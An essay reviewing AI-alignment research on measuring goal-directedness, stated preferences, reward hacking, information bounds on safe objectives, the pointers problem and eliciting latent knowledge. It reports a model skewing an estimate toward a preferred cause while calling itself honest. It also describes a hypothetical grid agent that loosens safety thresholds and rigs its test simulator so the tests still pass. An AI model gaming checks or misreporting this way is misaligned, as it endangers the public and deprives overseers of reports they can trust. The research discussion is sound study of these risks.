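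Rajcic and Søgaard argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) that there is no general way to choose among the goals we could attribute to a system. A mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just not to be hungry, and each added detail gives another candidate. With a second mouse, each one's best move depends on what the other will do, and the calculation soon becomes intractable. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goal-directedness measures how well a formal model fits a system and cannot be considered objective. That seems correct, but an overseer can still test attributed goals, just as people can check a weather model's forecasts even though the model only fits the weather. A test can separate two candidate goals wherever they predict different actions, and if they predict the same actions everywhere, either one serves the overseer equally well.

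A low score may also mean that a system is incompetent. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to remove this confusion by comparing a model with its own abilities:

GD = (actual score − random score) / (score with full use of its abilities − random score)

In one experiment, eight models, all since superseded, built towers from simulated blocks. In one task, the model had to find the two tallest blocks using noisy measurements, which it could repeat as often as it liked. A separate task tested how well it could measure a single block. Goal-directedness (GD) is the model's improvement over random choice, divided by the improvement it would achieve by fully using its measuring ability. If random choice gives a tower of 15 cm, full use of that ability would give 18 cm and the model builds one of 17 cm, GD is two thirds. Most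 models scored below 1, often because they took fewer measurements when measuring was one step of a larger job. Encouraging prompts helped only somewhat. The method assumes the goal is already known, so it can reveal that a model is not using its full ability, but not that it has a hidden aim.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also looks inside the network. In its behavioural tests, the open model GPT-OSS-20B had to navigate grids to a goal square. Rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference, as one would expect of a system that tracks the goal and not the layout. When a key that opened nothing was added, the model still reached the goal in 98.9% of runs, but it picked up the key in 17%, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards it. "It wants to reach the goal square" is therefore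 a good description of the model here, except that it sometimes went for the useless key.

Arghal and colleagues also trained probes, small programs that read information from a network's internal activity. The probes recovered a rough map of the agent's and the goal's positions, and the agent's moves were broadly consistent with it. This is some evidence for an inner objective, though a probe can recover information that the network doesn't use.

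### How consistent models' choices are

For language models, much of the evidence concerns what they say they prefer. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and made 23 models choose between pairs of them, answering only "A" or "B". They put each pair in both orders to cancel out any habit of picking the first option. Then they gave every outcome x an average utility μ(x) and a spread σ(x), and fitted these to the choices:

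P(x preferred to y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ turns the scaled difference into a probability between 0 and 1. This passes the test of shortness. There are 124,750 possible pairs, and the fit describes them all with 1,000 numbers.

The fit improved as models grew. Mazeika and colleagues also counted cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. Choosing at random would produce a cycle in a quarter of all triples, but the largest models produced them in under 1%. When asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. Probes could also predict the utilities from the networks' internal activity. Some of the rankings were disturbing, such as GPT-4o's, whose fitted utilities implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

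In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) repeated the comparison of countries and gave GPT-4o the option of having no preference. It chose that option for every pair, but a ranking of countries reappeared when they removed it. In other tests, they reversed the order of the answers on an opinion survey or asked for a number instead of words. These changes often shifted models' answers by more than countries typically differed in the human data.

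The two results are compatible. A person who insists that all lives are equal may still lean one way when forced to choose, and Mazeika and colleagues expected a model to deny the bias if asked directly. Khan and colleagues undermine the inference from a consistent ranking to a deeply held value. Other work also weakens that inference. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) cites a finding that the apparent coherence of a model's values depends strongly on how the model is asked. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) examines models' numerical estimates of what a person would prefer, based on the person's own description, and finds that no single utility function reproduces them.

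### Whether stated preferences drive behaviour

In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), Zhou and Ackerman tested whether models act on their ranked preferences. They repeated the forced choices with seven newer models, and the fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of the choices held back from the fit. Then they asked the same models to write essays, grant abstracts and incident reports, and to translate from Chinese. Each prompt described a competition whose sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. The model had ranked that outcome high in one version of the prompt and low in the other. Other models judged the results without seeing the prompts.

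| What differed between the two prompts | How often judges preferred the work from the first |
|---|---|
| Outcome the model ranks high, against one it ranks low | 51.2% |
| Explicit appeal to try hard, against none | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer or translator, against "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Harmful cause, against no cause | 40.5% |

The models did better work when asked to try hard, so they had room to improve, and the judges could tell the difference. How highly a model ranked a cause made no detectable difference to its work. A developer might welcome this, since an assistant that worked harder for causes it ranked highly would be unreliable.

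In other tests, models' preferences did affect their behaviour. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models how many spots there are on all living giraffes, and added that the user would donate to a good or a bad cause depending on whether the answer passed a threshold. In one run, an answer below 40 million favoured the good cause. Claude Opus 4.6 first estimated 54 million and gradually lowered its estimate to 36 million, while repeatedly describing its estimates as honest in its reasoning. In another test, models had to choose at random between leisure activities for a user. Several more often chose the activities they had said they preferred, even when they had a tool for making random choices.

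The two sets of results may differ because the model's action brings about the outcome more directly in one than in the other. A number above or below a threshold determines where the donation goes, whereas a better essay only improves the odds in a competition. An exploratory experiment by Betley and colleagues fits this explanation, since models put more effort into completing a money transfer when they favoured the recipient. Their evidence is limited because they often infer a model's values from the same behaviour that the values are supposed to explain, and they do not assume that a model pursues those values in other contexts. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise finds that preferences measured in isolated choices only partly predict what models do in games where the result also depends on other players.

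### Systematic and random error

If a system has a stable goal that differs from the overseer's, its failures should lean in a particular direction. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measure how far they do by giving a model the same task many times and splitting its error in two:

error = bias² + variance

Suppose the true peak load on the grid is 100 megawatts. A forecaster that always answers 110 has a squared error of 100, all of it bias. A forecaster that answers 90 half the time and 110 the other half has the same squared error, but all of it is variance. Hägele and colleagues define error-incoherence as the share of the error due to variance, so the first forecaster scores 0 and the second scores 1.

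One study tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming tasks and safety questions, usually with at least 30 attempts per question. In every setting, the longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its error that came from variance. Harder questions take longer, but that does not explain the whole effect. Among attempts at the same question, the longer ones still had a larger share of error from variance, although they were about as accurate.

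Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall. Their remaining errors were more systematic on easy questions and more random on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. Averaging E answers reduces the variance in proportion to 1/E, but the grid company's agent can't use this method because it can't restart a live server 32 times and average the results.

Hägele and colleagues expect the failures of advanced systems to resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Their data support only part of this, because their tasks had clear right answers, and they acknowledge that where the training objective is wrong, the resulting bias could dominate as other errors shrink. Bias is also different from having a goal. A faulty sensor may make a forecaster's predictions 10 megawatts too high every time, even though the forecaster has no goal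 of overestimating, while an agent set on disabling an alarm may try a different method on each run. The deliberate break-in at Hugging Face, for example, is hard to describe as random error.

### Modelling goals, behaviour or both

The argument for modelling a system's goals is that a goal is short to state and can predict behaviour in situations the data doesn't cover. A goal is also easier than a list of actions to compare with what the overseer wants, which in its simplest form is a ranking of outcomes. Modelling behaviour instead requires fewer assumptions. Behaviour is what causes harm, and engineers can count it. Their counts are valid even if the system has no goal in any useful sense, but only for the conditions in which they counted.

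The maze suggests a way to combine the two. The cost of describing a policy π with the help of a goal G is

L(G) + L(π | G)

where L(G) is the number of bits needed to state the goal and how the system pursues it, and L(π | G) is the number needed to correct the resulting predictions. For a chess program the goal does most of the work. For a thermostat it does almost none, and an engineer may as well write down the switching rule. Current language models seem to fall in between. A goal predicts much of what they do, provided that G includes the role and the prompt, and the corrections are too numerous to ignore, especially on long tasks.

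The corrections can also help distinguish a wrong description from an unreliable agent. Suppose the grid company describes its agent as trying to restart servers only when load is low, and lists the times the agent did otherwise. If those times are scattered at random, the description is probably right and the agent is unreliable, so a second check before each restart should help. If they all fall on cold winter nights, "restart servers at night" is the better description, and the same agent would approve the restart again on a second check.

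## How much an objective has to say to be safe

A goal is a useful description of a policy only if it is short. An objective that an overseer gives to a system must also specify enough that pursuing it does no harm, which tends to make it longer. People who expect a safe objective to have to specify a great deal often call the mapping from wants to behaviour complex and high-dimensional. That phrase conflates three claims: that the space of possible policies is vast, that the target has a long description, and that small errors in the description do a lot of damage.

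Each claim can be true without the others. A telephone directory is long, but a wrong digit spoils only one entry, whereas a safe's combination is short and useless if one digit is wrong. A single line, "never restart anything", is enough to pick out one policy from a vast space.

### A vast space of policies

Suppose the grid company's agent decides whether to restart a server by checking 20 yes-or-no features, such as whether load is high, whether it is night and whether a security update is urgent. These features can combine in 2^20 = 1,048,576 ways. A policy specifies whether to restart the server for each combination, so there are 2^1,048,576 possible policies, a number with more than 315,000 digits.

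An engineer labels 10,000 of these situations with the right answer. Each label rules out half of the remaining policies, which leaves 2^1,038,576 policies. In any situation she did not label, half of the policies that are left restart the server and half wait. Her labels therefore carry no information about the other 99% of situations.

Now suppose she knows that each feature adds or subtracts a fixed weight, and that the agent should restart the server when the total passes a threshold. Fewer than 2^400 policies have this form. The 20 weights and the threshold define a point in a 21-dimensional space. Each situation splits this space along a flat boundary, and the points on one side lead to a restart. About a million boundaries divide the space into fewer than 2^400 regions, and every point in a region gives the same policy.

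If the engineer picks her 10,000 situations at random, a weighted vote that is wrong in at least 3% of all situations has at most a 0.97^10,000 chance of matching every label. There are at most 2^400 such votes, so the chance that any of them matches every label is at most 2^400 × 0.97^10,000, which is less than one in a billion. She can therefore be almost certain that any weighted vote that fits her labels is right in more than 97% of all situations, including those she never looked at.

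The two cases have the same situations and the same number of labels, and differ only in their assumed structure. Structure therefore matters more than the size of the policy space, and a vast space is not an obstacle in itself.

But the assumption has to be right. If one combination of features calls for an exception, 10,000 random labels have only about a 1% chance of including it. And errors in 3% of the situations would be more than 31,000 errors, which could include every emergency. Whether that matters depends on how much harm those errors do.

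### The argument that value is complex and fragile

The best-known argument for the other two claims is in *Complexity of value*, by the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. He argues from three premises that an AI system would need preferences containing a large amount of information if it had to do the right thing without learning anything more from humans after its makers finished it.

**Intrinsic complexity.** What people value consists of many separate facts that no simple rule generates. Yudkowsky starts from the philosopher William Frankena's list of things people value for their own sake, including health, truth, beauty, friendship, freedom and adventure. He argues that most of these can be treated as mere means to happiness only when the optimiser is weak. A weak optimiser might give people more freedom because it makes them slightly happier, but a powerful one would find a more efficient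 source, such as a large number of brains set to maximum happiness.

Yudkowsky argues that the list is incompressible, meaning that no short principle reproduces all of it. He supports this with a counting argument. There are 2^8,000 strings of 1,000 bytes but only 2^7,920 strings of 990 bytes, so fewer than one in a trillion trillion of the longer strings has a description even 1% shorter. He accepts that this doesn't prove that every proposed principle fails, but offers it as a reason to expect failure.

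The counting argument applies to strings picked at random, however, and much of what people describe is far from random. Long tables of planetary orbits, for example, follow from a few equations. Yudkowsky thinks values are different. He argues that accurate belief has a simple core, which is to prefer simple hypotheses that fit the evidence, and that this is why brains that evolved to find fruit could go on to discover general relativity. He sees no such core in values, so a system that handles three kinds of moral problem well may fail on a fourth. This is plausible if evolution gave people a collection of unrelated preferences, but nobody has measured how far human values can be compressed.

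The fragility premise is that the value a system achieves falls steeply when its description of value is slightly wrong. Yudkowsky suggests that a system with 950 bytes of a 1,000-byte definition might achieve none of the value instead of 95% of it. The argument depends mostly on this premise, since a long description is not a serious problem in itself. A thousand bytes is about the length of a short news item, and computers routinely store descriptions a million times longer.

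The examples come from Yudkowsky's earlier essay *Value is Fragile*. A mind with nearly all human values but no dislike of repetition might replay one excellent experience forever. Another might settle for the feelings of discovery and love without caring whether they were about anything real. A third might go on making real discoveries with no conscious being left to enjoy them.

In these examples the parts of value combine like factors in a product, so a single zero makes the product zero. If they combined like terms in a sum, leaving out one of ten equal parts would lose a tenth of the value. Fragility depends on the kind of error as well as its size. The examples each omit a whole part, but a system that learned values from data might instead get every part slightly wrong. A product of ten factors that are each 5% too low is still about 60% of the full amount.

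Yudkowsky's argument concerns what a powerful system would have to want, and does not assume that the system would fail to understand what people value. A later note attached to *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, another of his essays, explains this and rejects the opposite reading. If a trained model already holds human concepts, a developer might be able to point to one of them in far fewer bits than it would take to spell it out.

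### What happens to whatever the objective omits

An incomplete objective can do serious damage even when value is a plain sum. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a world with L attributes and a person who wants more of each. Resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one attribute means less of another. Each attribute has a minimum value. The person gives a robot a proxy objective that includes only some of the attributes, and the robot keeps changing the world until the proxy is as high as possible.

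If an omitted attribute is still above its floor, the robot can lower it a little and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the proxy includes. That would increase the proxy score, so the score cannot yet be at its maximum. Therefore, if the process settles, every omitted attribute will be at its floor.

Their illustration is a system that recommends content. The designer cares about advertising revenue (A), the quality of engagement (B), the diversity of content (C) and the well-being of the community (D):

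U = A + B + C + D, with A² + B² + C² + D² ≤ 100

The second expression represents users' limited attention. The proxy is A + B, because revenue and engagement are easier to measure. Suppose A and B start at 1, and C and D at 7.

| Stage | A and B, each | C and D, each | Proxy score | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Part of the way | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

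At first the proxy works very well, because revenue and engagement are scarce and small gains in them are valuable. Someone who checked the results partway through would have good reason to approve the system, but continued optimisation leaves users worse off than they were at the start.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that, under two conditions, the robot will eventually reduce utility to any given level, however low, whichever attributes the proxy includes and whatever algorithm the robot uses. The first condition is that changing the world far enough in any direction becomes either impossible or undesirable, which is typical when each attribute has diminishing returns. The second is that at least one omitted attribute has a low enough minimum value.

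The second condition limits how far the result applies. In the recommender example, utility stops falling at 14.1 because pushing diversity or well-being below zero would free no more attention. A grid company whose proxy omits spare transformers may run out of them, but the number can't drop below zero, whereas public safety can fall much further if the proxy omits it. The model also assumes that every omitted attribute competes for resources with those in the proxy. If preserving something takes no resources, such as the agent's politeness in its messages, the argument gives no reason to expect it to disappear.

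### Proxies that cannot be hacked

A designer might hope to find a proxy that leaves things out but never misleads. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, worked out when one exists. Let J₁(π) be the average true reward that a policy π earns, and J₂(π) its average proxy reward. They call the pair of reward functions hackable if there are two policies π and π′ with

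J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

so that a move from π′ to π looks like an improvement and makes things worse.

Suppose a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner values more. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is safe as long as the robot can't act at random. If it can, this proxy is hackable too. Cleaning only the attic, half the time, earns 0.5 on the proxy and 0.5 in true value. Cleaning the attic 40% of the time and the kitchen every time earns 0.4 on the proxy and 1.4 in true value, so the proxy ranks the worse policy higher.

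Skalse and colleagues prove that when policies can vary continuously, a proxy reward can be hacked, meaning that some change of policy raises the proxy reward but lowers the true one. The only exceptions are when the two rewards rank all policies identically or one of them treats all policies as equal. The proof uses the fact that a policy's average reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each situation. The result still holds if we consider only policies that are close to the best possible under the proxy. With a finite list of policies, however, useful proxies that cannot be hacked always exist.

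They describe their definition as arguably too strict. It counts a proxy as hackable even if it conflicts with the true reward only over some strange policy that training would never reach, so a hackable proxy may never lead to hacking. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) propose a looser standard for proxies that correlate with the true reward under an existing policy. Such a proxy is hackable only if maximising it gives a lower true reward than the existing policy does. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) presents a repair method and proves that, under its assumptions, the repaired proxies meet this standard. The looser standard is also more useful to a company that already runs its grid tolerably well, because it tests whether maximising the proxy would make results worse than they are now.

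### A lower bound in bits

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) quantify how much information about the target, in bits, a proxy must contain before a highly capable agent can safely maximise it.

In this model, a designer has a true reward function r*, which gives every outcome (a complete course of events) a number between −1 and 1. The designer supplies a proxy r̂ without knowing which environment the agent will face. The agent then learns that environment thoroughly and chooses the policy with the highest average r̂.

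One of their examples resembles that of the grid company. A coding agent maintains the software for a utility's energy grid and is rewarded for reducing outages and passing simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, triggered when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent loosens the thresholds to reduce shutdowns and changes the simulator so that the tests still pass. These changes create a serious risk of a catastrophic blackout.

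The mutual information I(r*; r̂) is the number of bits of information that the proxy reward r̂ contains about the true reward r*. If the designer conveys all of this information in a message of k bits, such as a set of ratings or written principles, k must be at least I(r*; r̂).

Marklund and colleagues call performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold V†, which lies somewhere between the average results of two agents that don't know what the designer wants. The first agent also has no information about the environment. The best average result it can achieve, V₀, is useless but harmless, like that of a robot that falls over and lies there because an untrained network controls it. The second agent understands the environment perfectly but maximises an arbitrary reward function. Its average result is far worse, since a superintelligent robot of this kind would rearrange the world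 to suit a random formula.

Their theorem is

I(r*; r̂) ≥ (1/p) × d(V† ‖ q)

if the agent's average true reward is to reach V†. Here q is the baseline from maximising an arbitrary reward function: the average true result plus half its standard deviation. The proof needs the extra half because rewards can be negative. Attainability, p, concerns how likely a capable agent is to bring about one particular outcome if it tries, averaged over the environments it might face. The theorem uses the outcome for which this probability is highest. The remaining term is a divergence, which measures how far apart two probabilities are:

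d(v ‖ q) = v log₂(v/q) + (1 − v) log₂((1 − v)/(1 − q))

If one outcome in a hundred is safe, an objective must carry log₂ 100, or about 6.6, bits of information to pick out a safe one with certainty. Picking out a safe one only half the time takes about 2.3 bits, which is the binary relative entropy d(0.5 ‖ 0.01).

It is easiest to see why Marklund and colleagues divide by attainability in a simplified case they prove first. Each outcome has reward 1 if it is safe and 0 if it is unsafe. Each is safe with probability q, independently of all the others, and attainable with probability p.

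1. Sort the outcomes at random into L = 1/p lists, then draw one list at random and make its outcomes the attainable ones. Each outcome then has a one in L chance of being attainable, as required.
2. The designer has to supply the proxy before the draw. Afterwards the agent picks the outcome with the highest proxy reward from the list drawn. In effect, the proxy has already fixed a first choice in every list.
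3. In any one list, a share q of the outcomes is safe. For the first choice to be safe with probability v, the proxy must contain at least d(v ‖ q) bits about that list.
4. Since safety is independent between outcomes, information about one list is no help with another, and the bits add up. Doing very well on some lists and badly on others does not reduce the total, because d is a convex function of v. The proxy therefore needs at least L × d(V† ‖ q) bits.

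The designer is like someone who has to write a separate plan for each of a million possible emergencies, knowing that only one will happen and that no part of one plan can be reused in another.

### When the bound is prohibitive

With a threshold of 0.5, a baseline of 0.01 and an attainability of one in a million, the bound is about 2.3 million bits (roughly 290 kilobytes), or about as much as the plain text of a short novel. The table shows how the bound changes.

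| Attainability | Minimum with a baseline of 0.01 | Minimum with a baseline of 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|
| One in a thousand | 290 bytes | 1.1 kilobytes |
| One in a million | 290 kilobytes | 1.1 megabytes |
| One in a billion | 290 megabytes | 1.1 gigabytes |
| One in a trillion | 290 gigabytes | 1.1 terabytes |

Making the baseline ten thousand times smaller multiplies the minimum by less than four, because the minimum depends on the logarithm of the baseline. Attainability has a much larger effect, since making outcomes a thousand times harder to attain multiplies the minimum by a thousand.

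Whether these amounts of information are prohibitive depends on how the overseer supplies them. One answer to "which of these two is better?" carries at most one bit, so 2.3 million bits require at least 2.3 million answers. At a minute each, that is about 19 years of full-time work for one person, which a large developer could easily pay for. At an attainability of one in a billion, the answers would take 19,000 years. Text is a much cheaper source. Developers already train models on terabytes of it, although nobody knows how much of that information concerns what a particular overseer wants.

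Marklund and colleagues expect far larger numbers. They suggest that specifying a single outcome of a coding agent's work might take terabytes, and that a sufficient contingency plan might list millions or billions of outcomes. But the divergence term depends on how rare safe outcomes are, not on the length of a full description of one. For that term to reach a terabyte, safe outcomes would have to be rarer than one in 2 to the power of ten trillion. This is conceivable if an outcome is a huge log file, since almost every long string of bytes is gibberish. But a short rule can exclude gibberish, and the theorem assumes that no such rule exists.

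### Independent rewards

The theorem requires that the reward of one outcome carry no information about the reward of any other. The engineer faces the same problem when any of the 2^1,048,576 policies might be right, because her 10,000 labels give her no information about the cases she hasn't labeled. Real wants are more orderly than this, so someone who learns that a blackout on Monday would be terrible can infer a good deal about a blackout on Tuesday.

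Assuming independent rewards can have a large effect. If the company's true reward function is one of 2^400 candidates, then 400 bits, or 50 bytes, identify it exactly, however many environments the agent might face, and a proxy never needs more information than that. Independent rewards rule out such a short description because they make the target enormously long. Marklund and colleagues therefore assume the second of the three claims, that the target has a long description. They prove something closer to the third, that a short approximation of such a target is not even moderately safe.

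They acknowledge the limitation and extend the theorem to outcomes that fall into known groups. Rewards are equal within a group and independent between groups, so the agent generalises perfectly within each group but not at all beyond it. The same formula holds, with p now the attainability of a whole group. They argue that this need not help much. If the agent's actions have definite results, and each environment makes either all or none of a group's outcomes attainable, then the group is exactly as hard to attain as a single outcome.

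That condition is doubtful for broad groups. There are many ways to get through a heatwave without cutting anyone off, and an agent usually needs only one of them to be available. Suppose a group contains a million outcomes, each independently attainable with probability one in a million. The chance that at least one is attainable is 63%, and the bound falls from 2.3 million bits to fewer than four. The true value is presumably between these extremes.

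With a low bound, the theorem no longer rules out that a few bits are enough, but it doesn't show that they are. Broad groups can also include disasters under a harmless-sounding description. For example, "nobody loses power" also fits outcomes in which the agent has overloaded every line. How much an overseer has to specify therefore depends on how broad the groups can be before they include such disasters.

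### A fixed objective and a perfect optimiser

The theorem applies to objectives that score outcomes regardless of how the agent brought them about. Marklund and colleagues contrast these with objectives that judge actions directly, as when a system learns to imitate people. A company could forbid its agent to touch safety thresholds at all, which would rule out one route to a blackout without ranking outcomes. But Marklund and colleagues point out that very capable systems are promising because they could achieve things people don't know how to do, such as curing cancer, and designers have to reward the result to get that.

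The agent in the theorem also finds the policy with the highest proxy reward of all possible policies. Present-day training does not do this. Developers stop training early, or penalise the model for moving too far from its earlier behaviour, and then usually deploy the model with fixed parameters. Marklund and colleagues write in their abstract that their results apply to any objective produced by modern industrial methods. But in their conclusion they write that a system with fixed parameters is not explicitly maximising anything, and they leave open when such systems are safe.

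They also show that weaker optimisation can make a poor proxy useful. Start with a spread of policies P₀ that reflects no knowledge of the environment or of the designer's wants. Then favour policies with a high average proxy reward f(π), without moving too far from the starting point:

P(π) ∝ P₀(π) × exp(λ f(π))

The number λ is the optimisation pressure. At λ = 0 nothing changes, and as λ grows the agent approaches a perfect optimiser. Marklund and colleagues prove that, however few bits the designer can convey, some proxy and some positive λ give a better average result than V₀. This result, which they call Goldilocks' Law, requires only that some of the uninformed policies are better than others.

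The proof uses a proxy that adds random noise to a scaled-down copy of the true reward. As λ rises from zero, the noise cancels out on average, and the true reward increases at a rate proportional to how much the starting policies differ in true reward.

The useful range can be narrow. For example, suppose half the policies leave the grid as it is, with a true value of 0.5 and a proxy reward of 0. The rest prevent a few faults, with a true value of 0.6 and a proxy reward of 1, except for one policy in a million that loosens the safety thresholds, with a true value of −1 and a proxy reward of 10.

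| Pressure λ | Chance that the agent loosens the thresholds | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001% | 0.550 |
| 0.5 | 0.01% | 0.562 |
| 1 | 1.2% | 0.555 |
| 2 | 99% | −0.986 |

A little optimisation pressure improves the average outcome. By λ = 1 the improvement has started to shrink, and at λ = 2 a blackout is almost certain. The theorem guarantees that a good setting exists for some proxy, but it doesn't show how to find the setting or how large the gain will be. A developer who raises λ step by step would see the proxy reward improve at every step. Limiting optimisation also limits what the system can achieve, so a developer with competitors has a reason to keep raising λ.

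### Preferences learned during use

Yudkowsky, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, and Marklund and colleagues all reach pessimistic results for an objective that someone finishes writing before the system starts. The results change a great deal without this condition.

In the simplified proof, the proxy needed a good first choice in each of a million lists because the designer did not know which list would matter. If the designer can add information after the draw, only one list matters, and the minimum drops from 2.3 million bits to 2.3 bits. Marklund and colleagues mention three ways for an agent to keep learning what the designer wants. The designer can give feedback while watching it act, the agent can ask about outcomes it is unsure of, and it can find evidence of the designer's wishes in the environment. They leave it to future work to establish when this prevents a catastrophe.

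Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider a person who replaces the proxy at regular intervals, each time choosing the attributes that currently matter most per unit of resources. They prove that the robot then increases the person's utility at every step, provided that it wastes nothing and changes the world slowly compared with how fast the person reacts. In the recommender example, the designer could keep the proxy A + B and stop the system when all four attributes reach 5. Utility would then be 20, the highest possible, compared with 14.1 if the designer never intervened. If the robot can also hold steady every attribute the proxy leaves out, a proxy with only two attributes at a time is enough to reach the best possible state, however many attributes the person cares about.

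These guarantees depend on strong assumptions. If the robot may waste resources, it could ruin an omitted attribute for a negligible gain before anyone reacts, and the only safe choice is to switch it off at once. Holding unmentioned attributes steady is hard when nobody has a list of them. The person must also be able to tell which attributes currently matter most, and the robot must not interfere with changes to its objective. Yudkowsky likewise concludes that a system with complex and fragile values needs to accept corrections.

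Timing may be the hardest requirement for the grid company to meet. After the agent loosens the safety thresholds, the engineers see fewer outages for months, so any feedback they give during that time will be approval. Learning during use protects them only if someone is also monitoring line temperatures, or if the agent asks before changing the thresholds.

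## Translating human concepts into the system's own

The grid company's engineers want a healthy grid, and the falling outage count that misled them was only evidence of the grid's health. "Healthy" is a concept in the engineers' model of the grid, but the agent acts on whatever model its training produced. An objective about grid health therefore has to connect the two models, and that connection can fail even if the engineers know exactly what they want.

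### The pointers problem

The alignment researcher John Wentworth describes this difficulty in *The Pointers Problem*, where he argues that human values are mostly about latent variables in people's own models. A latent variable is something that a model contains but nobody observes directly. Trees, cars and other people's happiness are all latent variables in this sense, because people infer them from the light and sound that reach their senses.

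He considers an idealised person who picks the action a with the highest

E[u(X) | a]

where X stands for all the variables in her model, u says how good each combination of them is, and E averages over what she thinks is likely. She can only work with this average, but she cares about u at the true values. The engineer wants the joint on line 7 to be sound, and a convincing report that it is sound is no substitute.

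A system that serves her should therefore raise u itself, but the usual ways of learning from her give access only to her estimate of it. Suppose the system asks her to rank pictures of possible worlds. In Wentworth's example, a mass killing takes place in some of these worlds. She ranks a world lower if its pictures include news reports of mass graves but overlooks the killing in the others, so the system may learn that she prefers killings that stay out of the news. Asking her to rank the system's actions instead requires her to foresee their consequences, and some actions may not fit into her model, as genetic engineering would not have fitted into a premodern one. Watching what she does won't show whether she cares about variables that her choices never affect, such as the happiness of people she will never meet.

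If the system plans with her model of the world, it will repeat her mistakes. But if it plans with a better model of its own, that model may not contain the variables that u depends on. For example, someone may sincerely want ghosts to be happy, but an accurate model contains no ghosts.

Abram Demski, whose earlier posts gave the problem its name, replied that nobody should settle the correspondence from outside the person's point of view. If a system believes that the moon is made of blue cheese and the person doesn't trust that belief, she has no reason to want plans based on it, however well the system knows her values. People often discover that something they valued doesn't exist, and Demski wants the system to learn which ways of handling such discoveries they would endorse. This seems right for ghosts. It also makes the translation part of what the system has to learn from people.

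### When a concept has a counterpart

Suppose an inspector checks ten yes-or-no signs on every power line, such as whether it runs hot, buzzes or often trips its breaker. Half the lines are sound and half are failing. Each sign matches the true condition of the line 90% of the time, independently of the other signs. Recording the ten signs separately takes 10 bits per line. Recording first whether the line is sound, and then which signs are exceptions, takes

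1 + 10 × 0.47 = 5.7 bits

A system that learns to predict the signs therefore benefits from a variable that separates healthy lines from failing ones, even if nobody teaches it the word "healthy".

At a second company the ten signs are unrelated, but the engineers call a line healthy if it passes at least seven of the ten checks. Recording the signs takes 10 bits per line whatever variables the system uses, so learning to predict them would not lead it to form a variable for health. The system can calculate whether a line is healthy if someone tells it the rule, but it could not learn the rule from any amount of data about the lines.

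An engineer at a third company rests transformers so that they can "recover their strength". Heat damages a transformer's insulation permanently, so an accurate model has no variable for recovered strength. An agent told to keep the transformers well rested could schedule idle hours, or it could try to reduce failures, which is presumably the engineer's purpose in resting them. Facts about transformers do not determine which she would choose once she knew that rest does not repair them.

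The counterpart doesn't have to be perfect. In another of Wentworth's examples, a farmer wants his new hen to be third in the pecking order. This makes sense only because hens do form an order, with few cycles in which hen A pecks hen B, B pecks C and C pecks A. A handful of cycles would not matter, but if they were common there would be no third place.

### The diamond in the vault

Even when the system has a counterpart to a human concept, the overseer has to find it. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, studies this problem through a thought experiment about a vault that protects a diamond.

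An AI system operates the defences of a vault that holds a diamond, using sequences of actions too complicated for people to follow. One part of the system, the predictor, takes in the camera footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show. People judge these predicted videos, and the system carries out the actions whose video looks best to them. In some videos, the diamond appears safe because a thief has put a screen in front of the camera. The predictor must represent the screen internally in some form to predict these videos accurately.

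To get at it, the owner adds a reporter, a further part of the network that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions in ordinary language. People train the reporter on cases simple enough for them to be sure of the answers. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce:

direct translator: answer = q(t(z))

human simulator: answer = q(h(v, a))

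Here z is the predictor's internal state, and t translates it into the variables people use. The predicted video is v, the actions are a, and h gives the conclusions a person would draw from seeing them. In both cases q extracts the answer to the question, which in this table is whether the diamond is in the room.

| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
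| The diamond stays | The diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in plain view | An empty pedestal | No | No |
| A thief puts up a clumsy screen | An obvious fake | No | No |
| A thief puts up a perfect screen | The diamond | No | Yes |

Only the first three rows can appear in training, because in the fourth the people writing the labels would get the answer wrong. The two reporters therefore have the same loss. If a few labels are wrong, the human simulator has the lower loss, since it reproduces the mistakes.

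More cameras would help, and Christiano and colleagues recommend them. But they don't want to depend on cameras while a powerful system searches for plans that look good on every one.

### Attempts to separate the two reporters

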